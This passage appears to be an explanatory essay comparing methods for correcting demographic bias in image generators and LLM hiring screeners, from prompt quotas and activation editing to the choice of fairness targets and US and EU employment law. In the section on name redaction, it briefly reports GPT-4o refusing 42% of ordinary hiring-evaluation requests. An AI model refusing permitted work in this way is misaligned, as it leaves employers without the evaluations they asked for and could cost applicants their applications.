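If the target is 50% women, a model that starts at 10% needs its odds of generating a woman multiplied by 9, and one that starts at 30% needs them multiplied by about 2.3. A model that starts at 70% needs a multiplier of about 0.43, which shifts its output toward men. Calculating the correction therefore requires both a target and a measured baseline, and without the baseline even the direction is a guess. *DebFilter* first measures the default gender split for an occupation, then sets the strength of the correction to match, and can reverse its direction.

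DALL·E 2 picked a demographic group at random and named it in hidden words added to the prompt, so this method didn't require a measured baseline. It still required a target for how often each group should appear.

Measuring a model's bias once isn't enough, because the measurement may be imprecise. If three of ten test images show women, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A correction that would raise 30% to 50% would raise 7% to only 14%, and 65% to 81%. The strength of an instruction also differs between models and occupations, and is unknown until someone tries it. The correction therefore has to be adjusted based on the images the model produces with it.

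Simply telling the model about its skew does little. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a report of its earlier answers, with percentages, and asked it to match the target. The average error fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. One likely reason is that every request contained the same report, which pushed every answer in the same direction. *B-score* (2025) found that models gave less biased answers when they could see their own previous answers in the conversation, a record that changed after every answer. The improvement was largest on questions that called for a random choice.

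Bonna and colleagues use a program outside the model to keep count. It starts with a quota for each group and subtracts one each time an image of that group is generated. Once a group's quota reaches zero, the program removes that group from the options in the prompt. In a run of 50 images with nine races, each race appeared five or six times, and with a target of 90% women, the program produced 45 women and five men. The first images still reflected the model's bias, so stopping early would have produced a skewed set.

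Balancing by count also corrects only the attributes being counted, and only as accurately as the program can label them in the pictures. When the program balanced race, the skin tones it produced were all medium brown.

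## What works better than a fixed instruction?

Several remedies work better than adding the same sentence to every prompt. Some require only control over the prompt, so anyone who can write a short program around a commercial model can use them. Others require control over the documents the model reads, or access to its internal numbers, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the model. More access doesn't always produce better results. For images, one of the simplest methods has some of the best scores, but for hiring decisions the strongest results come from editing the model itself.

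### Choosing the person first

When a prompt asks for "diverse" people, the image model determines who appears. A program can instead pick a group for each picture, in set proportions, and write it into the prompt. OpenAI did a crude version of this for DALL·E 2 by adding words at random. In *PreciseDebias*, Clemmer, Ding and Feng trained a language model to fit the words naturally into the prompt.

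Suppose the target is for 12.6% of nurses to be Black. When a user asks for a picture of a nurse encouraging a patient in intensive care, the language model changes "a nurse" to "a Black nurse" about 12.6% of the time and names another group the rest of the time. Stable Diffusion then draws the picture from the edited prompt, with no changes to the image model itself.

Language models are bad at choosing in set proportions, so this small LLaMA model from Meta needed training. The team had GPT-3 write prompts that mentioned ethnicity, deleted the ethnic terms, and trained the LLaMA model to put such terms back. They then counted how often each group came up and trained the model further on underrepresented groups, in proportion to each shortfall. Ten rounds worked best for most groups. The training set had only 560 prompts, so the method takes fairly little computation.

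The images nearly always matched the assigned words. By the team's own labelling, 97.6% of about 4,500 images showed the assigned ethnicity, and all but six of 2,866 showed the assigned gender. The match rate for ethnicity was lowest for Hispanic people, at about 92%.

A search-and-replace program would take even less compute, but it makes mistakes. In "a construction worker stands next to a white truck", it treats "white" as the worker's ethnicity and leaves the prompt unchanged. Another program, which looked for mentions of people and added an ethnicity, produced "Hispanic Jim from accounting". A language model is useful for avoiding such errors, but ordinary code could pick the group with a random number generator, so the model would need no training in proportions.

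*FairImagen* directly compares assigning a group with giving an instruction. Stable Diffusion 3 made 12 images for each of 100 occupations. The paper's gender score is 1 for equal numbers of men and women and 0 for only one gender, so it can be converted to a distance from an even split. That distance averaged 42 points with no correction, 35 points with an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias", and 13 points when half the prompts for each occupation specified men and half specified women. The last figure should have been zero, so either some images didn't match the assigned gender or the labelling software made mistakes.

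The researchers treat this result as an upper limit, because people had to write the prompts for each image by hand. PreciseDebias automates that step.

As with DALL·E 2's hidden words, the expected demographic shares in PreciseDebias can't overshoot their targets if the images follow the prompts. It can still produce a female pope, because it doesn't check whether the request already determines who should appear. The proportions also hold only over many images. If each of ten pictures has a 50% chance of showing a woman, exactly five will show one only about a quarter of the time.

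### Keeping count

Counting the images removes that variation. The program by Bonna and colleagues stops offering DALL·E 3 a group once that group's quota is full, so it needs a record of which group each image shows. That record can come from the model's own report of the group it chose or from separate software that labels the image. Either can mislabel an image, which makes the count inaccurate.

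The order of the images matters too. In the 50-image run with nine races, DALL·E 3 had filled its quota of six Black people by the 35th image, and none appeared after that. Splitting a large job into small batches, each with its own quotas, spreads the groups more evenly.

However, small batches can't represent small percentages. Bonna and colleagues asked for 50 images with 90% white people and the rest spread over eight other races, which left five images for eight races. The program made at least one image of each, and the share of white people fell to 80%.

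If the labels are right, no group's total can overshoot its quota. But if the program keeps a single count across all requests, it could reach 50% women by drawing female nurses and male engineers. An image product would need a separate count for each kind of request, which is difficult when users ask for millions of different things.

Counting also misses how the pictures portray people. In another test, which didn't use counting, Bonna and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 a list of groups to choose from and asked it to illustrate headlines about career success. Of the 200 images, 93 had two panels, typically showing the person before and after succeeding. In 14 of them, the person's skin tone changed between panels, always from darker to lighter, and a program that counted everyone in those pictures would have recorded a diverse set.

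Specifying a count also can't produce people the model doesn't draw. Even when the target was heavily weighted toward light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced the four palest shades on a ten-shade scale.

### A new system prompt for each request

Park and colleagues had a language model write a new instruction for every request. Their method, FairPro, gives the user's prompt to the language model already built into the image system and has it identify stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity that might result. The model then writes a system prompt to prevent these problems, and this replaces the default one. The user's prompt stays the same. For "a female data engineer", the new system prompt should encourage variety in age, ethnicity and appearance but leave the gender unchanged.

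Writing the system prompt takes about 1.6 seconds. That adds 5% to the time Qwen-Image needs to generate a picture and 23% to the time for SANA1.5, which is much faster. Users of a commercial product can't replace its system prompt, but its developer can, and so can anyone who runs an open model.

The table shows bias scores for plain job titles, where a score of 1 is the worst. The middle rows show versions of FairPro with a part removed or changed.

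| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Written without seeing the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Written for the prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro, split into two calls | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The new system prompt was clearly better when it was written with access to the user's prompt. Without that access, it was only slightly better than the default, but still better than the fixed fairness instruction, which had made both models worse.

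The 0.746 for SANA1.5 may be partly luck. The two-call version, which uses the same reasoning but lists the likely stereotypes in one step and writes the system prompt in another, scored 0.791. Each version ran only once, so it is hard to know whether the difference is real. Tests on a separate set of prompts called TIBET do support some improvement. FairPro lowered the score there from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image and from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5.

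Much of the skew remained in every test. A score of zero isn't a realistic goal because it requires equal thirds across three gender categories, so even a set split evenly between men and women would score above zero. But 0.746 is still far from balanced. Age hardly improved. Across the four levels of prompt detail, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, but its age score fell only from 0.978 to 0.958.

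Quality fell only slightly. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right arrangement, neither model's score fell by more than 0.003. SANA1.5's score for how well its pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.275 to 0.262.

FairPro could overshoot, since it asks for variety without choosing who appears, and the unsigned bias score might not show it.

### Taking out the name

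None of these methods helps with hiring, because a real applicant already has a race and a gender. An employer can instead hide both from the model, which requires control over what the model reads but no access to the model itself.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested removing names in their study of Japanese hiring, where an instruction to ignore gender had made no clear difference. They used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal information, to replace the candidate's name in each application with a placeholder. The filter caught every name. In this part of the analysis, candidates with female names had an advantage of 0.139 points on the ten-point scale, and redaction removed 0.135 of it.

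This result is unsurprising because the male and female versions of each application differed only in the name. Redaction made them identical, and a model can't favour one of two identical files. The test shows that the filter works on Japanese names and that removing them doesn't noticeably raise or lower scores in general. It can't show what would happen with real applicants, whose files differ in many other ways.

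Even with the randomness setting at zero, 17% of the pairs of identical files received different scores. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.57 points, about four times the average advantage of a female name. This noise favours neither gender, but it could easily determine which of two similar candidates ranks higher.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests, so the researchers left it out of these results, even though it had the strongest lean toward women of the five models. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety training. A different placeholder, such as the neutral labels in Rozado's tests, might have avoided them. An employer should test for refusals before relying on redaction, since a refused request could mean a lost application.

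### Hobbies and languages

Redacting a name can't reverse its effect, but it leaves every other clue in place. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested such clues in Singapore, using 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés to cover four ethnicities and both genders. The variants had no names but differed in details that usually survive redaction, such as languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies.

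The models could accurately infer the intended ethnicity and gender. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. The models also favoured the details associated with Chinese and white men when making decisions.

This lean toward men is surprising because many name-based tests found a lean toward women. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest a risk. If a model favours women because of their names and men because of their hobbies, the two effects partly cancel out. Redacting the names perfectly would then leave only the preference for men, so the gap could change direction.

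An employer could also delete hobbies, which matter little for most jobs. Deleting languages is harder to justify, because speaking Malay or Tamil may be a real qualification for the work.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Activation editing tries to deal with all these clues at once by changing how the model represents the applicant. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. On average, activations for text about white people differ from those for text about Black people in a particular direction. Karvonen and Marks find that direction and remove the difference along it.

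They took their examples from the short profiles by Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for the white profiles and, separately, for the Black profiles. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
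4. While the model is running, move every activation v to that midpoint.

The last two steps are

b = ½ × (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The edit does the same for gender and applies to every word at every layer.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and both vary equally. If the white average is (5, 5) and the Black average is (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, so the midpoint is 4.5.

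Now the model reads the same résumé under two names. The white-sounding name produces (6, 3), which lies at 6, and the Black-sounding name produces (4.2, 0.6), which lies at 3. The edit moves the first back by 1.5 and the second forward by 1.5. Both end up at (5.1, 1.8), so the rest of the model treats them identically. Real names would also differ in other directions, so the match wouldn't be this exact.

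Setting the position to zero would also make the two equal. But zero lies well outside the range from 2 to 7, so the resulting activations would be unlike any the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

Using the midpoint also makes overshooting less likely. Unlike a fixed push, this edit moves every activation to the same position along the chosen direction, whichever side it starts on, so repeating the edit for that direction changes nothing.

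### How well the edit worked

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models, in the realistic hiring settings where anti-bias instructions had left racial gaps of up to about 15 points. With the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The prompts still included the instructions, so these results show the combined effect of both remedies.

The most encouraging result is that the edit worked on full résumés with pages of company text, even though its directions came from one-paragraph profiles. It also helped when the only clue to race was the candidate's college, which redaction would miss.

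To measure the cost, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Points lost | Score with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% |

The loss was negligible for Mistral but serious for the smallest model. Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, which may make it more sensitive to edits. Where the models already showed little bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so it probably didn't close the gaps by making the models accept or reject everyone.

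An earlier attempt was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan removed about half of the racial bias from two much smaller models with a related method, but their edit didn't carry over well to prompts with a different layout. It isn't clear whether the size of the models or the difference in method explains the weaker result.

The edit covers only the groups represented in its examples, here Black and white, and male and female. Adding age or disability would require more examples and more directions. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that pays to use GPT-4o or Claude can't apply it. The companies that run those models could apply it, but Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models.

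### Editing the request for a picture

In image models, the prompt embedding is a convenient place to make a similar edit, because the whole request passes through it before the model generates an image. *FairImagen* edits this embedding in Stable Diffusion 3 without changing the model.

The method starts with a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer". It looks for a simplified version of the embedding that keeps as much of the variation between prompts as possible but drops the directions that separate the groups. By itself, this makes people look oddly neutral. A firefighter lost his beard, for example. So the method adds some of the difference back, in varying amounts:

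new embedding = simplified embedding + ε × δ × ν

Here ν is the direction of a group, δ is an amount drawn at random from those found in real prompts about that group, and ε is a strength the developer chooses.

The table compares the results with those of an instruction and of assigned prompts. A score of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means only one group. The last two columns come from a test that corrected gender and race at the same time.

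| Method | Gender | Race | Gender, both corrected | Race, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.287 | 0.304 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.320 |
| Group assigned in each prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.690 | 0.478 |

FairImagen balanced gender much better than an instruction did, but assigned prompts were better than FairImagen in every column. For gender, assigned prompts also raised the image quality score slightly, from 0.574 to 0.586, while FairImagen lowered it to 0.541. On these figures, assigned prompts, which need no access to the model, are the better choice for someone who wants balanced pictures of engineers.

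FairImagen can also overshoot. When the researchers varied the strength of the added difference for firefighters from −5 to 15, the pictures went from mostly men to mostly women. Men and women were balanced at a setting slightly above zero, which the researchers attribute to the large number of men in the example prompts. A developer would have to find the right setting by trial and error, and it may differ between occupations.

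### The medieval blacksmith

The researchers' main argument for FairImagen over assigned prompts concerns requests where history suggests the person's gender. When they asked for "a middle ages blacksmith", the assigned prompts necessarily produced some women, while FairImagen produced mostly men. Results for "the Pope" and "the King of France" were similar.

The FairImagen paper concludes that its method respects a strong and justified gender cue in the prompt. That may be true, but the method has no step that checks history or whether a cue is justified. It is also a weaker correction than assigning prompts. An edit too weak to change a blacksmith may also fail to change a modern job with an equally strong stereotype, where the developer wants to remove the skew.

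The comparison also makes assigned prompts look worse than they need to be. The failure came from assigning a gender to every request, and a developer could add a check that skips requests for kings and popes. Friedrich and colleagues used a language model for this kind of check, which prevented most of the errors.

### Adding a direction

A simpler edit adds a direction to the embedding without removing anything. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, compute the direction for "female" by taking ten occupations, subtracting the embedding of "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor", and so on, then averaging the differences. For each new picture, a program picks a group at random and adds its direction:

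new embedding = original embedding + α × direction

The developer again chooses the strength α. The directions are stored in a table of 14 entries, covering two genders, four races and their eight combinations, so the method adds almost no running time.

Sambandham and Schön made 100 images for each of four occupations with FLUX.1-dev, using the combined race and gender directions at a strength of 1.25. They report entropy, which is 1 when groups have equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. This table shows the gender scores as the approximate share of the less common gender.

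| Occupation | Less common gender, before | Less common gender, after | Race score, before | Race score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 11% | 44% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Mechanic | 1% | 44% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Flight attendant | 8% | 44% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Nurse | 0% | 18% | 0.21 | 0.80 |

These are large improvements, and the pictures still looked like the right occupation. The occupation-match score fell only for mechanics, from 0.64 to 0.60. Sambandham and Schön describe all four occupations as new to the method, but their list of ten source occupations includes mechanics, so the mechanics result is a weaker test.

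Pictures of nurses improved least, probably because the push was too weak for such a strong stereotype. In a separate test that pushed every picture toward the opposite gender, carpenters became female at a strength of about 0.75, but nurses became male only at about 1.5. At strengths above 3, the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. Directions for gender alone worked better for nurses, raising the share of the less common gender to about 37%, but they did almost nothing for race. For firefighters, they lowered the race score from 0.17 to 0.08.

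The program picks a group at random for each picture, and these random choices set each group's share of the pictures. The strength of the push mainly determines how reliably a picture shows the chosen group, so a stronger push isn't the same risk here as in FairImagen's firefighter test.

The edit applies to the whole request, which is a problem for pictures of groups. Sambandham and Schön warn that adding one direction to "a team of doctors" could make every doctor the same gender and race. Their method also cannot give two people in one scene different genders, whereas a written prompt can at least ask for a female surgeon and a male nurse.

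## What should a correction aim at, and who decides?

A random draw over groups can hit almost any target, so someone has to choose one. For pictures of people, the main candidates are equal shares for each group, the group's share of the workforce, its share of the population, and the historical record. Whether the same pictures count as biased can depend on which target is chosen.

For example, women make up roughly 87% of registered nurses in the US, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the test by Raza and colleagues, all the nurses Imagen 4 generated by default were women, compared with 40% when the prompt asked for diversity.

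| Target | Women in the target | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +50 | −10 |
| US population | 50.5% | +49.5 | −10.5 |
| US nursing workforce | 87% | +13 | −47 |
| US Army Nurse Corps, 1944 | 100% | 0 | −60 |

The last row covers a hypothetical request for an army nurse from the Second World War. The corps admitted only women until 1955.

The instruction worked if the target is equal shares of women and men. Four of the ten images showed women, and a perfectly balanced model would produce four or fewer more than a third of the time, so this test can't distinguish the result from an even split. If the target is the workforce share, 87% women, the same images are an overcorrection, more than three times as far from the target as the images made without the instruction. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because a model that drew women 87% of the time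 would produce four or fewer in ten less than once in a thousand tries.

### The case for each target

The argument for matching workforce shares is accuracy. A picture of a hospital ward where half the nurses are men would mislead readers of an article about the shortage of male nurses. The objection is that workforce shares reflect past barriers as well as people's preferences, and a model that copies them shows the effects of those barriers to everyone who asks for a picture. Generated images can also end up in the training data of later models, which would pass the skew on to them.

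In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Marzia Binta Nizam and James Davis faced a harder version of this problem with the prompt "a person suspected of a crime". They chose equal shares as the target instead of arrest records, because those records partly reflect how the police work. Few people would want an image model to reproduce arrest rates, even accurately, so accuracy can't be the only reason to use workforce shares as a target.

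Equal shares avoid copying past exclusion and are easy to check, which may be why so many researchers use them. But an even split can misstate the facts, as it does for nurses. For race, each group's equal share also depends on how many categories the researcher lists. Black people would make up 33% of the pictures with the three categories Raza and colleagues used, and 11% with the nine Bonna and colleagues used, so a set with 20% Black people would fall short of the first target and overshoot the second.

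OpenAI chose world population shares as the target for DALL·E 2, so that each group would appear in proportion to its size, whatever jobs its members have been able to get. But the target depends on which population is used. Asian people make up 6.5% of the US population in the census figures used by Zhao and colleagues, and around 60% of the world's. If a fifth of a model's doctors are Asian, they are over-represented by 13.5 percentage points relative to the US population and under-represented by about 40 relative to the world's. There is no obvious way to choose between the two for a product with users in a hundred countries. Even knowing a user's location isn't enough, because the picture may be meant to be set somewhere else.

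Historical fact is the best-justified target when the request names a time and place. Google's Raghavan acknowledged this after the Gemini episode, and Wan and colleagues built their benchmark around historical fact. But it only helps if there is a record, and following a thin record can repeat its omissions. For most requests, such as "a nurse at work", history doesn't determine the answer.

None of these targets is best for every image. It seems reasonable to use the historical record for a picture of the Army Nurse Corps, workforce shares for an article about the profession, and something closer to equal shares for a careers poster, but the prompt "a nurse at work" doesn't specify which of these the user is making.

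### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis's answer is to ask. In their system, the user picks equal shares, figures for a particular country, world figures or shares of their own. If the choice calls for statistics, GPT-4o looks for the relevant demographic shares and returns them with sources and a confidence score. A program then divides the images among the groups:

images for a group ≈ group's target share × total images

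If a group's target share is 20%, ten of the prompts for 50 images would name that group. If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin tones unless the user has set a different fallback. The system doesn't change the image model, and it saves the target so that anyone can compare it with the pictures.

They tested this in April 2026 on 36 prompts, 30 of them occupations, mostly with a version of Stable Diffusion called Realistic Vision. Software sorted the faces by skin tone into light, medium and dark. The score for a set of pictures is

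error = sum over the three groups of (observed share − target share)²

With a target of a third for each group, a set of only light-skinned faces would score 0.67, and one that met the target would score 0. The average score across the occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, the share of dark-skinned people rose from under 2% to 30%. The system also moved three other image models closer to an even spread.

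The same test includes one of the clearest recorded overcorrections. EntiGen, a fixed method from Bansal and colleagues, raised the dark-skinned share for high-status jobs to 78%, which moved the skew from about −32 points to +45. For low-status jobs, where the model already generated many dark-skinned people, the share reached 93%. Nizam and Davis suggest that training captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so naming dark skin in a prompt has a much stronger effect. They didn't test this separately, and it is probably only part of the explanation, because their own prompts also name lighter-skinned groups and don't produce the same shift toward dark skin.

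For occupations, the audit doesn't directly test whether the pictures matched the declared target. The target is a set of racial shares, because official statistics come in that form, but the software measures skin tone. An equal split between the racial groups that GPT-4o lists needn't produce an equal split between light, medium and dark skin. The 0.030 therefore shows that the pictures became more varied in skin tone, but not how closely they matched what the user had asked for. The comparison is direct only for the six prompts that aren't about occupations, where the target is a spread of skin tones. The results for those prompts were good, and for the two about crime, every skin type came within two percentage points of its target.

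The study also never tested plain workforce shares. One setting came halfway, by averaging GPT-4o's figures with equal shares. In an example for doctors, GPT-4o put Black people at 5.8%, with a confidence of 0.82. With four groups, equal shares would be 25%, so the halfway target is

½ × 5.8 + ½ × 25 = 15.4%

For high-status jobs, this setting gave 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark faces, so it does change the output. But the 5.8% came from a language model and isn't an official statistic. A user who sees it next to a confidence score and a citation may not realise they still have to check it.

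The study does show that people who disagree about the target can use the same mechanism, including people with bad aims. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black people, 86% of the pictures for high-status jobs showed people with the darkest skin type. A user could exclude a group just as easily, a risk Nizam and Davis acknowledge.

They didn't study how real users would choose, and I suspect most wouldn't.

 

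Someone who types only "a nurse" will get whatever default the developer set, so the developer still mostly chooses the target.

### Why applicants are different from pictures

Nobody loses a job when an image model draws a woman instead of a man, so a developer can choose any demographic mix for a set of images. A job applicant, however, is individually entitled to a fair decision, regardless of how many people from their demographic group have already been selected.

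That is why a correction should aim for no gap between matched candidates, and why Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure.

A gap of zero between matched candidates doesn't guarantee equal pass rates across groups. Suppose a screening tool rejects anyone with a career break, and 60% of male applicants pass but only 40% of female applicants do. Changing the name on a CV doesn't change the result, so a matched-pair audit finds no gap, even though women pass at two-thirds the rate of men. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether the job really requires unbroken employment, which testing the model can't establish.

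### What US law asks of a hiring tool

US law has a name for each of these problems. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out one group and isn't necessary for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both, and it applies to AI hiring tools as to any other selection method, according to the National Law Review.

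The rule on treatment protects everyone. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a higher standard of proof for plaintiffs from majority groups (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects the Application of a Heightened Pleading Standard*). An employer whose model favours women can't defend itself by pointing out that most discrimination used to be against women.

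For impact, federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb. They generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Comparing groups by the ratio of their acceptance rates can give a very different answer from a matched-pair audit. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of White-coded candidates and 90% of Black-coded ones, a ratio of 0.98, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet Black-coded candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 percentage points and accepted only about a quarter of candidates. If that acceptance rate also held for the gender pairs, men's acceptance rate would be about 0.79 times women's, just below the threshold.

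A prompt that fixes the ratio by favouring whichever group is behind would treat matched candidates differently, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex. The safer remedy is to change the requirement that causes the gap between groups, such as the rule about career breaks.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rule on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate its use as far as possible, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating such cases. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law on disparate impact was unconstitutional. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines and that its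 agenda projected final action in November 2026.

But the opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The best-known AI hiring case depends on disparate impact liability.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says every application failed. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges Karvonen and Marks used to signal race.

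Workday argued that it only sells software and that the discrimination laws don't cover it. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the federal claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Lin gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also saw no basis in the law for treating software differently from a human who does the same job.

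In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the judge let claims under California law go ahead in June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. That ruling addressed whether the plaintiffs had made a valid claim, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

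Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

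The race claim concerns disparate impact, so someone relying on an anti-bias instruction couldn't fully answer it by showing that the model treats matched names alike.

### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law in a December 2025 audit. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using the fact that an AI made the decision as a defence against a discrimination claim.

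The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which means it requires conformity assessments and continuing monitoring. Developers must examine their data for possible biases, but the Act doesn't limit the gap between groups. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

So the New York and EU rules mostly require employers and developers to look for bias. They leave open how much is too much.

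### The political dispute

Both sides of the American argument say they want equal treatment. According to ESG Dive (2026), EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas said in June 2026 that Title VII protects all American workers equally. The administration argues that disparate-impact liability will lead employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results to balance their hiring by race, which is itself discrimination. This worry is plausible for AI, since a developer can steer a model toward a ratio with one sentence of instruction that no applicant would see.

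In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the rule. She argues that it rightly tests whether any screening tool measures what the job requires. AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, which makes intent very hard to prove. The career-break example supports her argument, because no test of matched names would detect the problem.

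The two positions are partly compatible, because a tool can treat matched candidates alike and also drop requirements that the job doesn't need. They conflict directly when an employer has found no better requirement and has to choose between unequal results and unequal treatment.

For generated text and pictures, the dispute centres on an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying language models that don't follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens those principles. The order's rules cover language models, but its examples include altered pictures of popes and Vikings. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documentation.

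The order bars developers from deliberately building ideological judgements into a model's output, except when the user asks for them or can readily see them. A secret instruction like the one in DALL·E 2 would be hard to defend under that rule, but a user who types "show diverse people" is doing nothing wrong. The exception is similar to what Nizam and Davis want, which is a target that the user can see.

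Critics object to the government being the judge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government was using its buying power to push its own views into AI models, and that this would make the models less accurate. Supporters can reply that any customer may specify what it buys, and that companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. That reply is weaker if a company maintains one model for all its customers because it is cheaper, since the public then also gets a model built to the government's specification.

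Truth-seeking also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. It rules out images of a female pope, but for "a nurse at work" a developer could use it to justify showing women in 87% of images. That still wouldn't settle what to show a user who wanted a careers poster.
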